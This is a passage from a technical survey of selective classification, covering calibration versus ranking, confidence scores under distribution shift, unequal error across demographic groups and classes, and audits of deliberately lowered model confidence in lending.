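The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction in which the correct one has higher confidence. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. The formula for AUGRC also includes the AUROC.

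The ten predictions have an average confidence of .823, but only 70% of them are correct, so the classifier is overconfident. Subtracting .123 from every score closes this gap. The error at .95 now scores .827 but still ranks third. The AUROC is still .71, because 15 of the 21 pairs are in the right order. A threshold of .677 now accepts the same seven predictions that a threshold of .80 accepted before.

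The same is true of any strictly increasing function φ, since s(x) ≥ t exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(t). The new threshold φ(t) accepts the same inputs as t did, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't change. Rescaling still helps a designer who applies Chow's rule directly to the score, but not one who chooses the threshold from labelled examples.

Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces every score in an interval with the accuracy of the predictions in that interval. In the example, all five predictions from .90 to .99 would get a score of .80, so no threshold could accept the first two without also accepting the error in third place. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against binning for this reason, and cites work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning consistently lowered the AUROC.

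A score's calibration can also improve while its ranking gets worse. *ShiftGuard* describes a logistic regression that predicts errors from softmax response and entropy, and a second version that adds the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. Adding the distance lowered the ECE from .026 to .019, although a difference this small could be noise, and lowered the AUROC from .924 to .881. Among the 5,000 most trusted images, the number of errors rose from 8 to 34. At 90% coverage the two versions made 282 and 286 errors, so the distance was mainly harmful among the most trusted predictions, which a cautious designer would keep.

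The worse ranking also reduced the coverage the system could certify. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% risk limit, the test used Clopper–Pearson bounds on 315 candidate rules, with 95% confidence that all the bounds held at once. Entropy alone gave 84.8% coverage, and the score that included distance gave 80.6%. Both had error rates of about 2% on the test images. With 250 calibration images, entropy still gave 70.8% coverage, but no threshold on the score with distance passed.

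These results come from one training run on clean images. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* contains no experiments on shifted data.

### Five sources of the gap

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares a selective classifier with an ideal ranking of the same predictions, which accepts every correct prediction before any incorrect one. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal accuracy is 100% up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. The *selective-classification gap* at a given coverage is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the ten-prediction example at 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy is .7/.8 = 87.5% and the actual accuracy is 75%, so the gap is 12.5 points. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

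The paper attributes the gap to five sources:

| Source | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not settle the label | Repeated labels, training that tolerates label noise |
| Approximation error | The classifier is too limited to find the best label | A larger network, or one that imitates a stronger network |
| Ranking error | The score puts likely errors above likely correct answers | Ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
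| Statistical noise | The evaluation set is finite | More validation data |
| Deployment slack | Training stopped short of the optimum, or the data shifted | Methods that adapt the classifier to the new data |

Labeling an image several times can correct an annotator's mistake, but it can't make an ambiguous image clear. Statistical noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

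Let η_h(x) be the probability that the classifier's prediction on x is correct, which equals 1 − r(x) when every error has a loss of 1. Ranking error at coverage c is the average of η_h over the fraction c of inputs where η_h is highest, minus its average over the inputs the system accepts.

Suppose η_h is .95 for half of all inputs and .75 for the other half. At 50% coverage, the best selection has 95% accuracy and a random selection has 85%, so random selection has a ranking error of 10 points. The ideal curve is at 100% at this coverage, because the classifier is right on 85% of all inputs and only has to answer 50%. Random selection is therefore 15 points below the ideal curve. The remaining 5 points come from noise or from the classifier's limits, and no confidence score can remove them.

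The researchers varied several of these sources separately. To test the effect of Bayes noise, they used the two moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The gap grew when they spread the points so that the crescents overlapped. On CIFAR images that several people had labelled, accuracy-coverage curves were lower where the labels were noisier. To test the effect of approximation error, they compared logistic regression with a small neural network on the two moons, and three networks of increasing capacity on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. More capable classifiers came closer to the ideal curve.

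One study of ranking error compared four scores on three networks trained for CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, slightly reduced both. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training and similar methods also affect accuracy, so these comparisons don't fully isolate ranking.

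To test distribution shift, the researchers distorted the two moons data, corrupted CIFAR-10 images at several severities, and ran a cancer detector on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap grew with the severity of the shift. The main experiments did not vary the amount of evaluation data or isolate the effect of incomplete training, so the case for those two sources is mainly theoretical.

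The paper also proposes testing for remaining ranking error by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking exists. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that no better ranking exists, because the second model may be poor, like the regression method in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark.

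The five terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, and they overlap. If both are averaged over the accepted inputs, Bayes noise and the classifier's extra error relative to an ideal classifier already add up to the selective risk, so adding ranking error counts some mistakes twice. (The printed formula for approximation error also penalises correct predictions of class 0 in a two-class problem, which contradicts the paper's description of the term.) The decomposition is a useful list of causes to investigate, but its terms are not shares of the gap.

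### What softmax response discards

A selective classifier can reduce ranking error by using information that the class probabilities leave out. The last layer of an image classifier computes the logits from a list of internal features. ViT-B/16 has 768 such features, and softmax response reduces them to a single number.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* describes what this reduction loses. For any given image, softmax response is sensitive to small feature changes along one direction, and small changes in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it almost the same. Two images can therefore have equal softmax response even though one looks much less like a typical member of its predicted class.

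Any smooth single-number score has this property, so the argument doesn't show that the lost information is useful. To find out, the researchers built a range of scores from distances in feature space and combined them with softmax response. Comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score. After they added softmax response, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. The distances mostly measured how clearly an image belonged to one class and not another, which softmax response already captures.

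Their remedy, CANARY, removes this overlap before measuring distance:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and discard them. On ViT-B/16 this leaves 256.
2. In the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax response into percentiles, using correct predictions on a validation set as the reference.
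4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with weight w on softmax response and 1 − w on the distance.

The designer chooses w on ordinary validation images and needs no examples of the shift. The best value ranged from .70 for the weakest networks to .95 for those whose softmax response already ranked well. CANARY needs no retraining and adds about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

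The researchers tested five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each. Of these, 75 were artificial corruptions at different severities. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. CANARY matched or improved on softmax response's excess AURC in 382 of the 385 combinations, and the three losses were tiny. The averages for three of the networks were as follows, with excess AURC and AUGRC multiplied by 1,000:

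| Network | Score | Excess AURC | AUGRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Softmax response | 58.2 | 98.2 | .854 |
| ViT-B/16 | CANARY | 57.8 | 98.0 | .855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Softmax response | 61.4 | 96.1 | .853 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CANARY | 56.9 | 95.1 | .858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Softmax response | 87.5 | 155.3 | .832 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CANARY | 78.0 | 153.3 | .841 |

CANARY's gains are consistent but modest. On EfficientNet-B4, excess AURC fell by 11% and AUGRC by only 1.3%. This pattern fits a method that mostly demotes very confident errors, which count most in AURC. But both metrics average over all thresholds, so a designer can't use them to work out how many errors with a softmax response above, say, .99 CANARY would catch.

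CANARY's main advantage over other distance scores is reliability. A widely used score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how features vary together, had an AUROC of .42 on ViT-B/16, worse than random. CANARY avoids such failures by giving most of the weight to softmax response. It also helps more where softmax response is weaker. In a test of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, CANARY raised the AUROC by 0.42 points for the version with the worse softmax ranking and by 0.08 points for the other.

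On two convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, the remaining directions alone held almost no information about errors, with an AUROC of about .55 to .57. That agrees with the poor result for feature distance in *ShiftGuard*, which also used a convolutional network on small images. CANARY also can't detect a confident error when the image's features resemble those of a typical member of the wrong class, because the distance is then small.

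### How a threshold fails on shifted data

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, as when a classifier for photographs of cats receives paintings of cats. With a fixed threshold, coverage can then fall and risk can exceed its limit.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration photographs score above the threshold, and the model misclassifies 16 of them. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. In fog, perhaps only 500 of 1,000 photographs score above the threshold, and the model misclassifies 40 of them, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk rises to 8%. The designer can restore 80% coverage by lowering the threshold, and needs only unlabelled photographs taken in fog to set it, but the risk would probably rise further. Restoring 2% risk requires labelled photographs taken in fog, and may be impossible at any useful coverage if errors in fog score as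 high as correct answers.

Chow's rule would avoid part of this problem if it used the true label probabilities. As long as the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same, every input the rule accepted would have an error probability below c, even if the mix of inputs changed. But a network's estimates of these probabilities can be badly wrong for inputs unlike its training data.

Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, measured the failure on text. A small layer on top of Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, was trained to label movie reviews as positive or negative. The system answered only when softmax response was at least .95, which a user would take to mean at most 5% errors. On new movie reviews, coverage was 84% and the error rate was about 1%. On 4,750 social media posts, coverage fell to 9% and the error rate rose to 15%.

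A drop in coverage at least lets the operator see that something has changed, but coverage doesn't always drop noticeably. When Schmaltz used the language model's own yes-or-no output instead of the trained layer, coverage fell only from 98% on reviews to 96% on posts, while the error rate rose from 7% to 22%.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Schmaltz replaces the softmax function with one that also depends on how the input compares with the training data. It uses three quantities:

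- *similarity*, q: the number of nearest training examples, counted outwards from the input, before the first one that the model misclassified or put in a different class
- *distance*, d: a number from 0 to 1, which is high if the nearest training example is close by the standards of the calibration set, and 0 if it is farther away than any seen there
- *magnitude*: the logits z₁, …, z_K

The output for class i is then

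p_i = (2 + q)^(d·z_i) / Σ_j (2 + q)^(d·z_j)

Ordinary softmax uses e in place of 2 + q and sets d = 1. For two classes with logits 3 and 0, ordinary softmax always gives the more likely class a probability of .95. With q = 98, the new function gives it .999 if d = .5, but .80 if d = .1. If d = 0, the function gives each class .5 for any logits. Two predictions with identical logits can therefore get very different scores, which rescaling softmax response could not produce.

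The full method, the SDM estimator, also restricts where the system may answer. A search over the calibration set finds a region in which, for each class, 95% of the examples have an output of at least .95. The system abstains outside this region, and it abstains on everything if the search finds none. Each cell below gives coverage and then the error rate among the answers:

| Rule | Phi-3.5, reviews | Phi-3.5, posts | Mixtral, reviews | Mixtral, posts |
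|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 84%, 1% | 9%, 15% | 87%, 1% | 10%, 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 83%, 1% | 7%, 13% | 84%, 1% | 6%, 9% |
| Bayesian last layer | 82%, 1% | 7%, 6% | 87%, 1% | 12%, 4% |
| SDM estimator | 68%, 1% | 1%, 0% | 74%, 1% | 2%, 5% |

Mixtral is a larger language model. A Bayesian last layer accounts for uncertainty in the final layer's weights. The SDM estimator brought the error rate on posts back to roughly the 5% limit, but by abstaining on 98% or 99% of them. For Phi-3.5, it answered 1% of the posts, or around 50. Even if all 50 answers were correct, the true error rate could be almost 6%, by the binomial bound at 95% confidence.

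The Bayesian layer also met the limit on average with Mixtral, at six times the coverage. But only 79% of the posts it labelled negative were negative, compared with 95% for the SDM estimator, which aims to meet the limit for each class and each predicted label. An operator who cares only about the overall error rate might reasonably prefer the Bayesian layer here.

The pattern was similar on 245 statements that the system had to classify as true or false. With Phi-3.5, softmax response gave 41% coverage and 13% errors, while the SDM estimator gave 12% coverage and no errors. With Mixtral, the search found no region at the 95% level, so the system answered nothing. Schmaltz points out that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift. But an operator can look up the training examples nearest to an input to get some idea of why the system answered or abstained.

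### Likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, focus on the ranking and start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. Among rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, accepting an input when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a cutoff lets through the fewest errors.

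This is the same ideal order as Chow's. By Bayes' theorem, with overall accuracy a,

η_h(x) / (1 − η_h(x)) = [p_c(x) / p_w(x)] · [a / (1 − a)]

so a higher ratio always means a higher probability of a correct prediction. The lemma's practical value is that it suggests estimating the two densities from the network's features, without relying on its class probabilities.

Heng and Soh do this in two ways. The first compares an input's distance to the nearest training examples that the classifier got right with its distance to the nearest ones it got wrong. The second fits bell-shaped distributions to the features of each group and compares the input's distances to the two centres. Their best scores for images add one of these comparisons to the logit margin.

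The scores were tested on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, with shifted images mixed with ordinary ones. Replacing softmax response with the best combined score lowered the average AURC from .084 to .050 for CLIP, a model that matches images with written class names. For EVA, a conventionally trained classifier, the average fell from .054 to .039 over the four datasets that cover all of ImageNet's classes.

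The logit margin alone, which needs no density estimates or training examples, gave .057 for CLIP and .041 for EVA, about four fifths of this improvement in each case. On Amazon product reviews from new reviewers, the logit margin was slightly worse than softmax response, and the best combined score lowered the AURC only from .139 to .136.

The gains also occur on unshifted data. On ordinary ImageNet images, CLIP's AURC fell by an even larger proportion, from .091 to .040. A better ranking means fewer errors at a given coverage, but the risk at a fixed threshold can still change when the data shift. The method doesn't restore a limit on risk, so a designer who needs one would still have to collect labelled examples from the new conditions.

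### Regions of competence in feature space

An earlier approach draws a boundary around the inputs on which a classifier should be competent. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) gave each input an "incompetence score", such as its distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. They set the cutoff so that 95% of the data from the original distribution scored below it, and accepted inputs from a new domain only if they did too.

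One classifier was trained on art, photographs and sketches, then tested on cartoons. Of the cartoons displayed, it correctly classified all nine with the lowest scores but only two of the nine with the highest. Across nine classifiers, nine types of score and 32 tasks, accuracy typically fell as the score rose, so score cutoffs excluded many errors.

The cutoff fixes coverage only on the original data, so in a new domain the region may contain most inputs or very few. Müller and colleagues prove that accuracy inside the region will be at least as high as on the original data, but only if, below some cutoff, familiar and new inputs cover the same range and the classifier is equally accurate on both. A designer can't check this without labels from the new domain. In the paper's experiments, the cutoff was useful for most of the shifts, but in some domains the system had to reject too many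 inputs to gain accuracy. Classifiers trained to withstand shifts were no more accurate inside their regions than ordinary ones.

Like a reliability domain, such a region marks where to trust the model, but it has no readable description. Its border is a threshold on a distance computed from hundreds of features. An operator can use the program to test whether a particular cartoon lies inside, but can't tell in advance which kinds of cartoon will, or write the border into a specification that a driver or doctor could check.

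### Deliberately altered inputs

Shifts can also be deliberate. Someone who can query or copy a classifier can search for small changes to an image that produce a wrong class with a high softmax response, so the error passes the threshold. Müller and colleagues count such attacks as covariate shifts, but a limit on risk calculated from ordinary calibration images offers no protection against them, because the attacker selects inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

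Feature-based scores make an attacker's search for an altered image harder only if the attacker ignores them. An attacker who knows the score can include it in the search, and an altered image that resembles a typical member of the wrong class would also pass CANARY's distance check. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* leaves attacks to future work. Its tests on ImageNet-A don't cover them, because those images are difficult but unaltered photographs.

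Schmaltz tested altered text by randomly shuffling the documents in the sentiment and fact-checking tasks. The SDM estimator reliably rejected the difficult cases, while the other methods generally did poorly. Random shuffling is a much easier test than an attack, because an attacker would select documents for their high scores.

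## Unequal error across groups and classes

The limit on selective risk applies only to the average error across all accepted inputs, so the error rate for one group of people or one class of images can be far above it, even when the data in use match the calibration data and nobody has altered the inputs.

Suppose that a classifier gets 45 of 900 inputs from group A wrong, and 40 of 100 from group B. A designer then adds a confidence threshold:

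| | Inputs | Errors | Error rate | Answered | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Group B | 100 | 40 | 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 850 | 28 | 3.3% |

Overall risk falls from 8.5% to 3.3%, but group B's stays at 40%. The system withholds 50 of group B's 100 predictions, and 20 of those are errors, the same number as among the 50 it gives. For this group, the confidence score worked no better than withholding predictions at random.

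Selective risk is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the accepted inputs. Abstention here reduces group B's weight from 10% to 6%, so the average becomes less sensitive to errors in the group that has most of them. A 5% limit on overall risk would allow 42 errors among the 850 answers, and all 42 could be among group B's 50, an error rate of 84%.

### Spurious correlations

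Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this effect in five datasets. In each one, some attribute usually goes along with the label without determining it, so a network can learn to rely on the attribute:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
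| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Chest tube or other support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to detect the fluid can learn to look for the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because some may not have been diagnosed yet. A confidence threshold may not catch the errors, since the absence of a tube can make the network confident that there is no fluid.

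The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and attribute, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. The networks had no information about the groups. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On MultiNLI, where the worst group gained most consistently, its accuracy rose from 65% at full coverage to 75% at 50% coverage, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the second-worst group's therefore increased from 1.5 to 5. Results were similar with Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence score.

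### What the margin distribution predicts

Whether a group gains or loses depends on how its correct and wrong predictions are spread over the confidence scale. Jones and colleagues describe this spread with a *margin*, which is the confidence score if the prediction is correct and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Unlike the probability margin and the logit margin, this margin depends on the correct label. For two classes, they convert the softmax response p into the confidence score ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = .5 and about 1 at p = .88.

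With a threshold of τ, the system is right on inputs with a margin of at least τ, wrong on those with a margin of −τ or less, and abstains in between. If F(m) is the share of a group's inputs with a margin of at most m, the accuracy among its answers is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Suppose that the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different means:

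| Mean margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Coverage at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

If the centre of the curve is above zero, the wrong predictions lie in a tail, so raising the threshold removes a larger fraction of them than of the correct ones. If the centre is below zero, the correct predictions lie in the tail, and raising the threshold removes a larger fraction of them instead.

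Jones and colleagues prove that, for certain symmetric distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls steadily if it is lower. The proof covers any symmetric distribution that is "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function F is concave up to the mean. Bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves have this property. Average accuracy can therefore improve while one group's accuracy falls, as happened on CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%.

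Starting above 50% accuracy is a less reliable sign that abstaining will help a group whose margin distribution is lopsided. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, so the theorem didn't apply. Their accuracy rose and then fell as coverage decreased. Group B in the first example also starts above 50%, at 60%, but gains no accuracy from abstention, which could not happen if its margins followed a bell curve.

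### Gaining less than other groups

Abstention can make a classifier more accurate on a group while widening the gap between that group and others. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each selective classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of correct and wrong answers but draws them at random from all groups. In the two-group example, the system gives 822 of its 915 correct predictions and 28 of its 85 wrong ones. Under the reference, group B would get about 54 correct answers and 13 wrong ones, an error rate of 20% instead of 40%. On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than under the reference.

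They also derived a condition that the worst group must meet to do as well as the reference at every threshold, assuming its accuracy starts above 50%. Predictions with almost no confidence, which a low threshold removes first, must be more common in the worst group by at least the ratio of the error rates. If the error rate is 40% in group B and 5% in group A, these predictions must be at least eight times as common in group B. A larger initial gap makes this condition harder to meet, so abstention tends to widen existing gaps.

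This suggests closing the accuracy gap between groups before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a network to minimize loss on the group where it is highest. It requires group labels for the training examples but not for new inputs. The networks had much more similar accuracy across groups, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell, at close to the rate of the random reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

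Equal accuracy across groups at full coverage would not ensure equal accuracy once the model abstains, because the effect of a threshold depends on each group's whole margin distribution. Group DRO also happened to make these distributions more similar, but it protects only groups that were labeled before training.

### Later evidence on groups

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found that when a model predicts a number instead of a class, a minority group's predictions can also get worse as coverage falls. They propose requiring every group's predictions to improve whenever coverage is reduced, and prove that this holds if the model's features satisfy "sufficiency", meaning that once the features are known, group membership gives no further information about the target.

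*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstention lowered the overall error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. On income data, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

Abstention is not always uneven across groups, though. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions. At 80% coverage, gender made almost no difference: the models abstained on 19% to 22% of predictions for female students, male students and students of unspecified gender. Abstention varied more by school year, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper attributes this difference to how hard each group is to predict, and so does not describe it as unfair. These figures only measure abstention, so error rates on the remaining predictions could still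 be unequal.

Checks by gender or age alone can also miss smaller groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for evaluating fairness only on coarse groups and says that abstention by confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. When its own method has little data on a subgroup, it relies on evidence from the broader groups that contain that subgroup instead of abstaining.

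If the system knows each person's group, the designer can set each group's abstention rate directly. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), by Schreuder and Chzhen, does this and also requires the share of positive predictions among answered cases to be the same in every group. With enough abstention, such a classifier can meet this requirement and still be as accurate as an unconstrained one that answers every case. The approach assumes that whoever handles the unanswered cases does so accurately and fairly.

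### A risk limit for each class

Error rates can be as high on a difficult class as on a difficult group. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, give the example of N1, a sleep stage that is hard to recognize from brain recordings but of great clinical interest. In one of their datasets, N1 made up about 5% of the recordings held out from training. With a 5% limit on overall risk, Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm kept the overall risk to 4.5%, but its error rate on N1 was extremely high.

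SCRIB sets a separate threshold t_k for each class k. It works with any trained classifier that outputs a score for each class:

1. List every class whose score reaches its threshold.
2. If the list contains one class, give it as the answer.
3. If it contains several, abstain and show the list to an expert.

To choose the thresholds, the program minimizes the share of abstentions plus a penalty of 10,000 times the squared excess over each class's risk limit. Exceeding one limit by one percentage point adds as much to this total as abstaining on every input. The program adjusts one threshold at a time, restarts from ten random positions, and usually finishes in a few seconds.

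Lin and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, heart recordings (ECG) and two sets of sleep recordings. The limit for every class was 15% on the ECG data and 10% on the others. The table gives the average excess over the limit, in percentage points:

| Dataset | 2017 algorithm | SCRIB with one shared threshold | SCRIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 5.7 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Sleep (ISRUC) | 8.6 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
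| Sleep (Sleep-EDF) | 16.9 | 16.3 | 0.9 |
| ECG | 46.2 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The 2017 algorithm was at a disadvantage because it was designed to meet the limit only on average. The version of SCRIB with a shared threshold is a fairer comparison because it minimized the same penalty as the full method. It did much worse than the full method on all four datasets, so the separate thresholds improved the results substantially.

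SCRIB limits the error rate among inputs that truly belong to a class, not among answers that name that class. Suppose the system answers 100 X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and 1,000 from healthy patients, and gets 10% of each group wrong. If it labels all the misclassified healthy patients as COVID-19, only 90 of its 190 COVID-19 answers are correct. A doctor who sees the answer "COVID-19" would need a limit on the share of those answers that are wrong.

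### The data that separate limits require

A limit for each class or group requires enough examples of each one. In SCRIB's statistical bound, the number that matters is how many examples of the class the system answers, not the size of the calibration set. (As printed, the inequality bounds the chance that the observed error rate is too high. A user is more concerned that it is too low, but a bound of the same form applies in that direction.)

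The X-ray dataset had only 34 COVID-19 images outside the training set. Half were used to choose the thresholds and the other half to test the system. Even if the system classified all 17 test images correctly, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate on COVID-19 images would be 16%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 correct answers and no errors. Since COVID-19 images made up 1.7% of the held-out set, a random sample would need about 1,700 X-rays to include 29 of them, or more if the system abstained on some. The X-ray dataset was also the only one on which SCRIB's advantage over the best alternative was not statistically significant.

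A strict guarantee requires evaluating the thresholds on a separate set of labelled examples that weren't used to choose them. Lin and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments, arguing that the resulting bias is negligible when there are far more examples than classes. That is plausible for thousands of sleep recordings but not for 17 X-rays.

### Rejecting predictions as unfair

Another approach keeps the overall threshold but adds a second reason to abstain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC), which also rejects predictions that appear discriminatory, based on two checks.

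The first check uses rules that a program finds in the classifier's predictions on a validation set. For example, the classifier might predict a low income for 90% of women aged 60 to 69 who work in sales, but for only 40% of men of the same age and occupation. IFAC keeps such a rule if the difference is statistically significant and if the opposite prediction is more common among people outside the sensitive group. A new prediction that matches a rule goes to the second check.

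The second check, situation testing, compares the person with similar people in the training data. It finds the ten most similar white men, who serve as the reference group, and the ten most similar people from all other groups. If the share with a high income is more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men, IFAC considers a low-income prediction unfair. It then applies one of two confidence thresholds:

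| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the checks | Give the prediction | Abstain |
| Fails the checks | Abstain | Give the opposite prediction |

Lenders and colleagues reverse predictions that are both unfair and uncertain because they think such predictions are probably wrong. Reversing them also lets the system meet its coverage target when there are too many unfair predictions to reject.

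When IFAC abstains for unfairness, a reviewer sees the rule and the similar cases. In one example, many of the white men similar to a black woman in management had more education and worked longer hours than she did, so a reviewer might keep the low-income prediction. In another, the similar white men matched the woman in education and hours, so a reviewer would have reason to overrule the prediction. Like a reliability domain, the rules describe kinds of input in readable terms, but they identify where predictions differ by race or sex, not where the error rate is high.

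The researchers tested IFAC at 80% coverage on US income data. The table gives the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The false-negative rate is the share of people with high incomes whom the classifier labels as having low ones:

| False-negative rate | No abstention | Confidence threshold | IFAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| White women | 57% | 54% | 44% |
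| Black men | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Black women | 60% | 67% | 49% |
| Men of other races | 44% | 30% | 41% |
| Women of other races | 59% | 54% | 52% |

The ordinary threshold widened the range from 27 to 40 points, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' findings on images and text. With XGBoost, another tree-based classifier, the threshold lowered the rate for white men from 29% to 20% and raised the rate for black women from 62% to 80%. IFAC narrowed the range to 20 points for the random forest, partly by making the classifier worse for white men than it was without abstention. The estimates for the smallest groups are very rough, with standard errors above 20 points for women of other races.

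IFAC is also less accurate than the ordinary threshold. The random forest was right on 78% of people with no abstention, 83% with the ordinary threshold and 80% with IFAC. On Wisconsin reoffending data, IFAC had a smaller effect with the random forest and practically none with XGBoost. Lenders and colleagues attribute this to criteria that flagged too few predictions, and a looser setting did make the random forest's error rates nearly equal across races. They consider IFAC's explanations its most important contribution, but did not test whether reviewers make fairer decisions with them.

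### What happens to the people a model rejects

If a model abstains more often for some groups, their members more often go through a different decision process. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means under UK law, using hypothetical cases of consumer credit and reoffending. A lender may have little data on some kinds of applicant, so its model is uncertain about them more often and sends them to manual review. These applicants wait longer, and the outcome depends more on which loan officer they get.

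Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone. The lender would have to show that abstention is a proportionate way to reduce errors, which may be difficult. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides of a risk algorithm in bail decisions were no better than random, and loan officers might not do better. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they acknowledge that the officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse.

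An institution could also use abstention to turn people away on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that doesn't want certain customers but could get into trouble for rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for them, then sends them through a review so burdensome that they give up, which leaves few outright refusals on record.

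Researchers trained models to lower their confidence on a chosen kind of input while still predicting the correct label. In a test on loan data, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the dataset. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have revealed the lowered confidence.

The manipulation leaves a trace in the model's calibration. The researchers aimed for around 60% confidence on the targeted applicants, but the model classified 94% of them correctly. An auditor who groups predictions by confidence would find that those near 60% are correct more often than their confidence implies. Over all predictions, the expected calibration error rose from .009 to .029.

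A dishonest lender could give the auditor false confidence scores, and an honest one may not want to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender commits to one model and proves that its scores on the auditor's test cases came from that model. It then proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below an agreed limit at every confidence level, so the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

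For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per test case on a laptop, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a network that predicts age from photographs of faces, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. Detection also becomes less reliable as the number of targeted people among the test cases falls. A model can fail an audit because it was badly calibrated by accident, so failure does not prove bad intent.

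Passing the audit doesn't mean a model treats groups equally, either. If a lender has too little data on a group to predict its repayments well, the model's low confidence may be perfectly calibrated. The lender would then pass the audit while sending most of that group to manual review.

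## Where semantic descriptions of inputs come from

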